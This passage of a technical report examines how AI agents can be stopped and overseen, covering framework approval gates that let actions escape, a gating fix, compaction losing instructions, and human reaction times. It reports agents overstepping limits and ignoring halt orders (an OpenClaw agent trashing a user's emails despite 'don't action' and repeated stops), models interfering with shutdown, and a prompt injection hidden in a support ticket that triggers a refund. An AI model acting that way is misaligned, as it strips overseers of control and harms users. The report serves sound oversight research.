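Fetching a web page may look like a read, but it can also disclose information, because the agent sends the address to an outside server and the address can contain private data. Waghmare and Sufi examined recordings of agents under attack and identified the harmful action in 29 of them. A rule requiring approval for every write but not for reads would have caught 18 of these actions. A rule that also treated web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read other data would have caught all 29.

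### Plans made of many steps

A plan can become hard to reverse even if each step can be undone. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and each undo has a 98 percent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.98²⁰, about 67 percent. Cancellation fees also add up, free cancellation periods expire, and other people begin to rely on what the agent has done.

Steps that are each a normal part of the job can also cause harm in combination. In an example from *Cordon*, an agent investigates a system failure by reading logs that contain a secret key. It summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Nothing leaves the system until the agent posts the message. If the summary includes the key, posting it is the irreversible step, but a reviewer who saw only the message might not recognise where the text came from.

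*Cordon* therefore holds all of a task's outgoing effects and checks them together before releasing any. In 45 risky workflows, it stopped every violation before it took effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) similarly proposes that a multi-step task should commit only if the whole task meets the required conditions.

An ordinary database transaction cannot simply stay open for an agent's whole task. Gray wrote that the transactions of large banks and airlines lasted a second or two. A transaction locks the records it changes, so a long one keeps others waiting. Sometimes two transactions deadlock, each waiting for the other. Gray estimated that deadlocks increase with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size would make them 16 times as common. Agent systems that hold back effects for a whole task have to work on copies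 or accept that others will see some changes early.

Stopping an agent halfway can be worse than letting it finish or never starting it. An agent moving customer records to a new system might delete some originals before it has saved the copies. If an overseer halts it at that point, those customers may be missing from both systems. Ordering the steps carefully reduces this risk. If the agent deletes nothing until it has checked every copy, halting it leaves at worst some duplicates.

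An overseer who has stopped an agent partway must decide whether to leave the work as it is, reverse it or complete it. Reversing is not always best. If an agent has booked three flights but the hotel is full, Microsoft recommends offering the customer another hotel before cancelling the flights, and leaving the choice to the customer. The overseer also needs to know which effects a reversal can't undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a control screen that shows which steps it can restore and marks the effects it cannot, so that the overseer doesn't expect an undo button to reverse everything.

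### How far the comparison with movement holds

An agent's action, like a person's movement, must be stopped before its final stage, which can come before anyone sees the result. In the key-press experiments, the finger muscle became active about a tenth of a second before the key registered. Similarly, a database transaction can be final before the databases receive the decision. Success also depends on which step the stop must prevent, as it did when people tried to halt a mouse movement. For example, an overseer may be too late to prevent a payment's capture but early enough to have it cancelled before settlement.

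Engineers can move an agent's commit point much further than experimenters can move a person's. The time from muscle activity to a registered press differed by only about 60 milliseconds between two key-press studies that used different buttons, whereas a mail program can wait an extra 30 seconds before sending a message. How long an agent's actions take today is therefore weak evidence of how long they have to take, and later designs can add deliberate delays to give the overseer more time.

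When people stopped a movement of one hand, the brain also briefly suppressed muscles in the resting arm. A software agent may have many actions under way at once, but stopping one doesn't suppress the rest unless engineers build that in. In some frameworks, pausing one action leaves others running.

The largest difference is that an overseer can lose control of an agent's action before its effects are complete. A person who stops their own movement controls their body until the movement ends, and an interrupted key press leaves nothing to repair. An agent's request, however, passes to a mail server, a bank or another company while its effects are still unfolding. The overseer then has to act quickly and also get the cooperation of whoever holds the request.

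## Do the stop controls in agent frameworks hold actions back?

The stop controls in agent frameworks often fail to hold actions back. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, July 2026) tested the approval gates, cancellation and timeouts of six widely used agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. None of the six held back every action it should have. The most serious failure was that another action could go ahead while a person was deciding whether to approve the first. This happened in all five frameworks that can require approval before an action.

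### Four promises

Khan tested whether the frameworks keep four promises:

- While a run waits for approval, no side effect that the approval is meant to control goes ahead.
- A rejected action never happens.
- After a pause, each action happens at most once.
- Once the software has reported a cancellation or a timeout, no further action takes effect.

No framework guarantees all this in writing. Khan inferred the promises from the controls' names and documentation. For example, LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, writes that calling its `interrupt` function suspends "graph execution" and that the graph then waits indefinitely for an answer. Its instructions cover several branches that pause at once but don't mention that a branch without a pause keeps running. Khan therefore treats the failures as mismatches between what an operator would expect and what the software does, and leaves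 the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

His tests replaced the language model with a fixed script that requested the same tools every time, so any failure came from the framework. The tools did nothing except record when they ran. The frameworks included LangGraph 1.2.7, its JavaScript edition LangGraph.js 1.4.7 and CrewAI 1.15.1. Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

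| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action after approval | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | No |
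| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No gate before actions | Not tested | Yes | Reports the timeout only after the action |

The version of CrewAI that Khan tested asked for human feedback only after a tool had run, so it had no approval gate that could fail.

### What happens beside an approval gate

Suppose an agent handles a complaint by requesting two tools in one reply. One refunds $400 and needs approval. The other emails the customer to confirm the refund and needs none. The framework starts both at once. The refund pauses for approval, but the email goes out. The framework then returns control to the program that shows the approval request to a person. If the person rejects the refund, the customer has already received the confirmation.

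An overseer can't stop the email by reacting faster, because the agent sends it before the approval request appears. In one test, Khan's agent sent a real web request, which arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection. He also varied the pause in LangGraph from zero to two seconds, and the second action went ahead in all 20 repetitions at every length.

To find out which actions escape, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with three to eight steps and one approval gate. LangGraph runs steps that are ready at the same time as a group, and a pause prevents it from starting the next group.

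| Position of the action | Went ahead during the pause |
|---|---|
| In the same group as the gate | 577 of 577 |
| In a later group, on another branch | 0 of 331 |
| After the gate, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The gate therefore held back the actions that came after it, but it did not pause other actions that had started at the same time. To make the confirmation email wait, a developer can place it after the refund's approval or give it its own gate.

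Khan argues that any framework that runs branches in parallel must choose among three designs. It can make every action in a group wait for all of that group's approvals, which gives up some parallelism. It can let actions take effect during a pause. Or it can check each action at the moment it would take effect, using a component that branch scheduling does not control. None of the frameworks he tested made the actions wait.

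### How often models cause the failure

An action can escape in this way only if the model requests several tools in one reply. Khan measured how often this happens on ten tasks he wrote himself, each with one consequential tool and two that only looked up information. Each model attempted each task 100 times. GPT-4o requested the consequential tool in the same reply as a look-up in 14 percent of the runs in which it used that tool, and in 75 percent on its worst task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 percent.

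Three other models almost never did so when Khan ran them through OpenRouter, a shared service. To check whether they were being cautious, he removed the consequential tool and left only the two look-ups. GPT-4o requested both together in 12 of 15 trials, but the other models did so in none of 90, so their near-zero rates were not evidence of caution. Through a different provider, Llama 3.3 70B combined the calls in 8 percent of runs, and in 90 percent of runs on one task. A newer Gemini model did so in 2 percent of runs on Google's own service, and a newer DeepSeek model stayed at zero. Newer models may well behave differently.

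Next, Khan connected four models to LangGraph and gave each of them the three tasks most likely to cause the failure, 100 times each. The consequential action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs in which the action escaped |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

The action ran despite the stop control every time the model combined the calls. GPT-4o produced similar results with LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

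The 215 failures show only that a pause on one branch doesn't hold back actions on another. The models had combined a consequential action, such as a refund, with harmless look-ups, but Khan's test program put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, with no gate of its own. If the program had attached the gate to the action itself, LangGraph would probably have held the action and let only the look-ups go ahead. It held all 363 actions placed after a gate in the random workflows.

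Requesting two consequential actions together is more dangerous, because approving or rejecting one may leave the other unchecked. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team. GPT-4o requested both changes together in all 500 runs.

The models were more careful on tasks that Khan had not designed. He recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. In the 71 replies that requested a consequential tool, neither model requested a look-up in the same reply. Claude always requested one change at a time, while GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 such replies. Khan therefore calls the fault latent in everyday use, meaning that the frameworks permit it but the models' usual behavior mostly avoids it.

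That habit may not last, and an attacker can override it. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside look-ups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. With the same separate approval branch as before, the refund went ahead during the pause in all 121 of these runs. This could also happen in ordinary work, since the reference solutions for 60 of τ-bench's 165 tasks require at least two changes.

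### Actions that happen twice

An approval can also make an earlier action happen again. Suppose one step of a LangGraph workflow charges a customer's card and then pauses for a person to approve shipping the goods. When the person approves, LangGraph restarts the step from its first line, so it charges the card again before the goods ship. In Khan's random workflows, the step containing the approval gate restarted in all 1,000 cases.

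Code before a pause is meant to run again when the agent resumes. LangChain warns developers about this and advises them to put side effects after the pause or in a separate step. One respondent in the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* calls this behaviour "the contract". Actions before a pause should be *idempotent*, meaning that repeating them changes nothing further. Setting an order's status to "approved" is idempotent, but charging a card usually isn't. LangChain also recommends checking prices, stock and policies again after a long pause, because the facts behind the approval may have changed.

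Three of the frameworks avoided the repeat in Khan's test because they save completed work and reuse it when the run resumes. But Khan's August follow-up, *Resume Means Resume* (2026), points out that LlamaIndex Workflows reruns code that comes before a wait in the same step, and that the framework's documentation tells developers to make such code safe to repeat. An agent moved from one framework to another may therefore behave differently without any error message.

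The follow-up also tested what happens when several processes deliver the same approval at once, as might happen if someone clicks "approve" twice and two servers handle the clicks. If the second approval arrived after the first had finished, the action did not run again. When the approvals overlapped, each process could run the action. In 36 of 40 test conditions every process did so, and ten simultaneous approvals could cause ten payments. The longer the action took, the more time there was for a second approval to start it again. Khan also reproduced the failure in all ten attempts with two processes on separate machines.

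Crashes can also make agents repeat work. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run continues "without re-running completed work", but CrewAI 1.15.2 ran completed steps again. LangGraph 1.2.9 kept the results of finished tasks across an approval pause, but when Khan killed the process and restarted it, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded. An agent restarted after an emergency stop may therefore repeat actions it had already completed.

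### Actions that land after a cancellation

A tool can finish its work even after an operator has cancelled the agent's run and the framework has reported it as cancelled. Whether this happens depends on how the developer wrote the tool. Python can interrupt an asynchronous tool at points where it waits for something, such as a reply from a server, but it cannot interrupt a tool that is busy on a separate worker thread in the same way. In LangGraph and the Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks, the same action stopped cleanly when written as an asynchronous tool but went ahead when it ran on a worker thread. In LangGraph.js, even the asynchronous version went ahead, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt that kind of operation from outside.

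An operator pressing the cancel button cannot see this difference. The screen shows a cancelled run in either case.

Joshi found the same failure in his own agent program, Crewroom, when he ran it from the command line. He pressed Ctrl-C during a command that took 30 seconds. The program immediately recorded the result as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect. About 30 seconds later, the program exited with the code that normally means success. This happened in all three attempts. A model that reads "aborted" may run the command again and repeat the action.

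Under Joshi's requirements for a reliable stop, the program should end the current tool, check for a stop before it starts any tool or sends any request to the model, withdraw approval requests that are still on the screen, and stop any helper agents. To end a running command, it can kill the command's whole group of processes, although this may leave work half finished. Afterwards, it should tell the model whether each action never started or started but didn't finish. In Joshi's tests, no new tool or model request started after a stop, and the failure involved a command that was already running.

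### Actions that land after a timeout

A timeout fails in much the same way. When the deadline passes, the program that called the agent receives a timeout error, but the tool then completes its action anyway. If the program retries, the action may happen twice.

The six frameworks differed more here than in any other test. LlamaIndex Workflows stopped the action. The OpenAI SDK rejected a timeout on a tool it could not interrupt, so a developer would discover the problem while building the agent. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the action had taken effect. LangGraph and the Microsoft framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. The failures of these two are therefore weaker evidence against the frameworks than the other failures.

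Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that records each completed activity so that long workflows can survive crashes. Temporal did not repeat a completed action after a restart, but other actions went ahead while an approval was pending, and some took effect after a cancellation or timeout. According to Temporal's documentation, an activity receives a cancellation only if it checks in regularly. In the tests, an activity that checked in stopped in time, while one that didn't kept running.

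### User reports and later versions

Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers for similar problems and found 13 reports by other people, in the LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex trackers. Six described repeated work after a pause, two described runs that continued after cancellation, and five involved several approvals at once. In one case, a LlamaIndex user cancelled a run, but it continued to the end.

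The five reports about several approvals concern software that mishandled the answers to more than one pending request. None describes an action that went ahead while someone was deciding. Khan suggests that operators may never notice such an action, or may blame the tool. That is plausible, but his most serious failure still has no confirmed case outside the tests. The collection also can't show how common any of the failures are, because most users never file a report and LangGraph has the largest tracker.

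LangGraph's developers have fixed parts of the problem. They merged a repair for single pauses and closed three bugs involving parallel pauses in January 2026. A maintainer's request for a general solution was still open when Khan wrote in July. Khan reported that LangGraph could save its records in the wrong order, so that after a crash one computer repeated an action and another did not. Other developers reproduced the fault, and three proposed changes would correct it. Khan also found that two faults reported in LangGraph's 1.1 releases no longer appeared in version 1.2.9.

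*Airlock*, published in November, compares later versions but relies on documentation and released code instead of repeating Khan's tests. For version 0.24.0 of the OpenAI SDK, it lists no way to stop synchronous tools, which cannot be interrupted while they run. LangGraph 1.2.16 stops the process doing the work, but a tool call may already have started. CrewAI 1.15.28 lets developers run a check before each tool call, but the call can still go ahead if the check crashes. All the controls that hold an action beforehand run inside the agent's own software, not at the device or service that carries out the action.

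### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every side effect has to pass. Before a tool acts, it sends the gate the identity of the run, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. It may proceed only if the gate answers "release". The gate checks the following conditions in order and stops at the first that applies:

| Condition | Answer |
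|---|---|
| Someone has cancelled the run | Refuse |
| The gate has already released this action in this run | Refuse as a duplicate |
| Someone has rejected this action | Refuse |
| The action needs approval | Hold until someone decides |
| None of these | Release |

In the complaint example, the developer would mark both the refund and the confirmation email as needing approval. The framework could still start both at once, but the gate would hold both. If a step restarted after an approval and tried to charge the card again, the gate would match the key and block the charge. A tool still running after a cancellation could finish its calculations, but the gate would block it from acting.

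The key has to stay the same when an action repeats. The developer can build it from the order number, for example, or the request details. If the framework creates a new key each time, the gate will treat the repeat as a new action. If two different actions share a key, the gate will wrongly block the second, but at least that mistake is visible.

SoundGate blocked all the failures that Khan reproduced in the six frameworks. When he repeated the 1,200 live runs with it in place, no action escaped. Adding SoundGate to a Python agent took 22 lines of code, plus a change to each tool that acts on the world.

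Khan also tested whether the gate disrupts legitimate work. GPT-4o completed 20 τ-bench conversations with the gate and 20 without it, and an automatic approver accepted every change immediately. The gate released all 20 changes the agent requested. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change, and 3.3 at most, while a whole conversation took more than half a minute. The agent's success differed between the two conditions in eight conversations, and it sometimes did better with the gate. Khan attributes this to random variation in the models, but 20 conversations are too few to rule out a small effect.

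These figures leave out the time a person would take to decide and the time needed to save each decision to disk so that it survives a crash. If the gate saves each decision before answering, a typical check takes about 7 to 11 milliseconds. In that mode it handled about 12,000 actions a second with 128 programs using it at once, far more than a single agent would need.

Khan proved that a model of the gate's decision rules keeps the four promises for any number of runs and actions. He also checked about 75 million possible states of the model, covering requests that arrive at the same time. He then compared the actual program with the model over 12 million random operations and found no difference. The work exposed two faults that ordinary testing had missed, one of which could have released the same action twice. The proofs do not cover the network, the disk or the standard software libraries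 that the program depends on.

The gate can hold actions back only if no side effect can bypass it. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, that tool acts without any check. A catch-all function that runs unrecognised tool names would create the same gap, and in one test Llama invented tool names in 117 of 1,000 runs. Khan therefore shows how to make the operating system block a tool's network connections to anything except the gate. A forgotten tool then produces an error instead of sending an email. Files and shared memory need separate restrictions, since a tool can act through them without using the network.

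The gate also has to be running. If a tool cannot reach it, the tool must not act, so a fault in the gate halts the agent's consequential work. For irreversible actions, this is usually the better way to fail. An operator can have a small program reject an action after a set time so that it doesn't wait forever.

The gate cannot recall an action it has released, so for the overseer the commit point becomes the moment of release. An action with several stages, such as a card payment that is authorised and then captured, needs a decision at each stage.

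## Does an agent stop when it is sent a message to stop?

An agent often carries on after someone tells it to stop. In an experiment by Munirathinam, two OpenAI models finished their task in every trial despite an order to halt, while a Google model stopped in 80 percent of trials. The model receives a stop message only between steps, and the message then competes with the task the agent is already doing. Instructions from early in a long conversation can also be lost when the software shortens the conversation.

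### Waiting for the next step

A model reads new text only when the harness calls it, so a message that arrives while a tool is running has to wait. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps. According to its *Steering queue* documentation, an ordinary message does not interrupt a tool call that is already running. If the model has requested several calls to run in sequence, OpenClaw finishes the current one, skips the rest and then shows the model the message. If the calls are running in parallel, it lets all of them finish. Users can also choose settings that hold a message until the whole run is over.

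Suppose an agent has started a command that moves 300 emails to the trash at five a second. After 10 seconds, when 50 emails have been moved, the owner sends an order to stop. The command runs for another 50 seconds and moves the other 250 before the order reaches the model. The latency of an in-band stop therefore includes the time left in the current command, which a faster model would not shorten. The owner may not realise that the order is still waiting, because a message can appear in the chat before it reaches the model.

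### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was sorting her email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

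The agent began to move emails to the trash without asking. One of its commands carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue was following on her phone, and a screenshot that Willison (2026) describes on his blog shows when she sent each message:

| Time | Yue's message | Does OpenClaw now treat it as a stop command? |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No |
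| 6:01 pm | "Do not do that" | Yes |
| 6:02 pm | "Stop don't do anything" | Yes |
| 6:03 pm | "STOP OPENCLAW" | Yes |

None of these messages stopped the agent. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it, and the deletions ended when she killed all the processes there. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue's explanation was that her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary, and that her instruction to wait was lost as a result. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it answered that it did and had violated it. That answer is poor evidence that the agent still had the instruction in view earlier, because her question repeated it.

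Compaction can explain why the deletions began. It explains less convincingly why her later messages failed to stop them, since those messages were new. The screenshot doesn't show whether the messages were waiting in a queue or the model had read them and continued.

A shorter message might have worked. Commenters pointed out that a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The software recognises the word and aborts the run without passing it to the model. Version 2026.2.24, released within days of the incident, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run (OpenClaw, 2026). The current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* includes all three of Yue's orders. But the phrase has to be the whole message, so "Please stop deleting my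 emails" would still go to the model as ordinary text.

### How compaction loses an instruction

Most agent software compacts the conversation when it fills about 90 to 95 percent of the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) examined which instructions survive compaction. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch without copying the original, basing their version on it or using the internet. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

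In real coding sessions, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to change about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. If a summary omits some of the agent's progress, the agent can usually recover it by rereading its files, but a user's instruction may exist only in the conversation.

Yue's instruction was the kind that can be lost in compaction. Salle and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived compaction about 17 percent of the time. That work used mostly open-weight models, which anyone can download, with relatively small context windows.

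An agent that has lost a rule won't necessarily break it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how often agents do. Each agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then worked on other things, and finally received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Chen tested seven models on nine such rules, three times each. No model broke a rule that was still in view. After a single compaction, the models broke the rule in 30 percent of trials. The rate was zero for GLM-5.1 and 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

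To check whether the missing rule was the cause, Chen had other models judge whether the summary still contained it in 81 of the trials. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 trials where the summary kept the rule and in 40 percent of the 63 where it did not. The results also depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in about one trial in 15 when it worked from its own summaries, and in about eight in 15 when it worked from DeepSeek's.

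Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so ordinary compaction may do less damage. When the word limit fell from 300 to 15, violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. Compaction raised violations of arbitrary company policies by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not destroying a live database, by only 6. Models often refuse to break these safety norms even if nobody has mentioned them. An instruction to wait for approval is more like a company policy, because deleting old emails is not wrong in itself.

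A summary can also introduce instructions that the user never gave. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 prompts that agent systems use for compaction and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. In one example, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. In the summary, the next step was to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found. After compaction, the agent could not tell this invented plan from an established fact. In the same way, a list of emails to suggest for deletion could become a plan to delete them, although there is no evidence that this happened to Yue.

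Developers can reduce the risk by keeping important rules outside the conversation. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tells users to use a particular project file for rules that must persist. Yue's agent saved her rule to a memory file after the incident. In Chen's tests, violations fell to zero when the software restored the rule after every compaction. This keeps the rule in the model's context but still relies on the model to obey it.

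### Halting an agent in the middle of a task

Munirathinam's experiment tested whether agents obey a halt order they receive while working. The agent had to check a server's health by looking up its disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, then write a summary. It chose its own commands, all of them read-only. After the first or second command, it received an order to stop issuing commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The order appeared either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

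| Model | Place of the order | Agent mentioned the order | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, later repeat | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In the first experiment, the two OpenAI models ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the order to stop, roughly the rest of the health check. When the order was in the conversation, they typically finished the work, wrote the summary and only then mentioned the order, sometimes with an apology.

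These look like trigger failures, because the order came with several commands still to run. A faster order would probably not have helped.

A model has good reason to ignore orders in command output, which can include text from files, web pages and strangers' emails. An agent that obeyed all of it would be easy to hijack. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could misuse the halt order. The conversation is a more trustworthy place for the order, but the OpenAI models only acknowledged it there.

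The same models withdrew much more often in another experiment, in which the server displayed a notice barring automated access before the agent had run any commands. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials and GPT-4o in 15 of 20. Across four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents withdrew in 66 of 80 trials. Munirathinam attributes the difference to agents being committed to finishing once they have started. But the task and the wording of the notice also differed between the experiments, so the comparison does not show that this is the cause.

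These results come from a short, harmless task. An agent that runs two more read-only commands before reporting may be wrapping up rather than defying the order, although the order explicitly forbade this. The same agent might behave differently if it were deleting files. Newer models have replaced the ones in the table and may behave better or worse. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini behaved differently in the same setting, which is reason enough for operators to test the model they use.

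Munirathinam also cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models interfered with a shutdown in order to complete their task.

### Changing the task is different from stopping

Other researchers have studied how models respond when someone interrupts them with new information. As with a halt, the model has to notice the message and change course. But it succeeds in these studies by finishing a revised task, whereas an agent told to halt should take no further action.

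In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a map and a discussion forum. About 60 percent of the way through each task, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. The researchers wrote these messages so that an agent would need them to get the right answer.

When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 percent of tasks within 30 further actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 44 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 38 percent, and the three open-weight models between 23 and 30 percent. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the interruption. The failures partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks, so the failure rate does not measure how often the agents ignored the message.

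One failure resembles the behaviour of the OpenAI models in the halt experiment. An agent was comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user changed the starting point. It could acknowledge the change but leave the old starting point in the form, so its final answer described the wrong route. An overseer who sees an agent reply "understood" should therefore check what it does next.

An interruption can also arrive while the model is still thinking. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, first released in October 2025, interrupted models as they worked on mathematics and programming problems. They used open-weight models because commercial services do not let outsiders intervene at that stage. There were three kinds of interruption:

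| Interruption | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| The software ends the reasoning and demands an answer | The model continues to reason inside its answer, which can become ten times as long |
| A message asks the model to hurry | The model gives up reasoning almost at once, and accuracy falls by up to 30 percent on hard problems |
| A message changes the problem | The model doubts the change and continues with the old version |

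The models' accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when a change to the problem arrived late in their reasoning. The researchers partly prevented this by adding a sentence, written as if it were the model's own thought, saying that the user had verified the change. On the easier mathematics problems, the added sentence prevented the drop entirely. So the models could often use the new information but did not trust it. Distrust may also be one reason agents disregard a halt order in command output.

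The software ended the reasoning by closing the section reserved for it, but this was not a forced stop because the software then requested more text from the model. Some models continued reasoning in the comments of a computer program. They could not have continued anywhere if the software had stopped requesting text.

### Stops that do not depend on the model

Munirathinam tested an out-of-band stop by adding a program that scanned every tool result for a halt order. When it found one, it ended the agent's loop before the model's next turn. The program stopped the agent in all 120 trials, which covered six models on a simulated task, and never stopped an agent by mistake in 60 trials without an order. When the same six models were left to decide whether to stop, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials and took 195 further actions in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped every time, while the other five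 each stopped in at most 5 of 20 trials.

The perfect score follows from the design, since a model cannot request another action if nothing calls it again. The halt order was the same text in both conditions, but it became reliable once a program acted on it without going through the model, as OpenClaw now does with the phrases it recognises. An overseer can therefore send an out-of-band stop from an ordinary chat window, provided that the software intercepts it.

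Some products have separate controls for redirecting an agent and stopping it. Replit, an online programming service, has a "Steer now" button that passes a message to the working agent and a "Stop" button that interrupts its work. OpenClaw warns that a stop request in ordinary language does not confirm that the agent has stopped, whereas its stop commands report what happened.

An out-of-band stop can leave some of an agent's commands running. Munirathinam's program acts after a command has returned its result, so it cannot interrupt one in progress, and some agent frameworks report a cancellation while a tool is still working. A command that OpenClaw has started in the background needs a separate instruction to end it. The documentation advises users to ask the agent to do this, so this part of the stop is in-band again. Yue avoided the problem by killing all the processes on the computer.

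Killing the processes can leave work half done and gives the agent no chance to tidy up or report. If a cooperative agent is sent a message instead, Munirathinam's rules for the halt order allow it to complete the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state before it explains what it has done. A message is therefore a reasonable way to stop an agent that is only reading files or drafting text. If the agent is deleting emails, the overseer should stop the software first and then find out what is missing.

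## How quickly can people and automated monitors raise a stop?

People supervising an agent usually need several seconds to decide to stop it, and minutes if they first have to work out what is wrong. Automated monitors often need little more than a second, and some only a few hundredths of a second. Both miss some harmful actions, and reacting faster doesn't help with those.

People need about 200 milliseconds to cancel a key press in the laboratory, and a human overseer will need at least that long to stop an agent. Laboratory participants are already looking at the arrow when it turns red, they know that this will happen on a quarter of trials, and red always means stop. An overseer may have to spot one odd line in pages of output after weeks without trouble, and then judge whether the agent has made a mistake or taken a sensible step that looks strange.

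### Drivers who have to take back control

Drivers supervising automated cars face a harder task than pressing or not pressing a key. When the car reaches a situation it can't handle, it usually alerts the driver with a takeover request. The driver then has to look up, understand the traffic, choose a response and get their hands and feet back on the controls.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Takeover time ran from the alert, or from when the hazard appeared if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, more than ten times as long as a typical stop in the laboratory. Averages for the conditions tested ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

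Much of this range reflects how much time the drivers had. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in very urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency. In the slowest study, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they took over after about 20 seconds. A long takeover time can therefore mean the driver saw no need to hurry. Someone watching an agent seldom sees a countdown to the commit point, and may not know whether to hurry.

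Comparisons within the same study show what else affects the time:

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed before the takeover | 1.19 s longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Alert instead of no alert | 0.58 s shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 s shorter |

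The figures for closed eyes and for the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. Because people take over faster the second time, overseers will probably be slowest in their first emergency, and they may face only one.

These times are averages. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers can take much longer, and that collisions happen among these outliers. Drivers' times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer. One earlier review judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered ten seconds adequate.

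A fast response can also be a poor one. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times went with more abrupt manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and somewhat more crashes. It also found that takeover times were 65 percent shorter with alerts. Urgent requests were associated with longer takeover times, which conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding.

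### Noticing a fault without an alert

Agents often make mistakes without giving any alert. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find such mistakes. Thirty-six people each completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent error that passed the checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

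People found and fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks. Those tasks took 10.8 minutes on average, versus 5.8 minutes when people missed the error. The longer time includes repairing the code, so the difference overstates how long people take to notice a problem. An agent that takes a step every 3.75 seconds would complete more than 170 steps in 10.8 minutes. A person who needs that long to understand the work can check it before release but has little chance of stopping it in progress.

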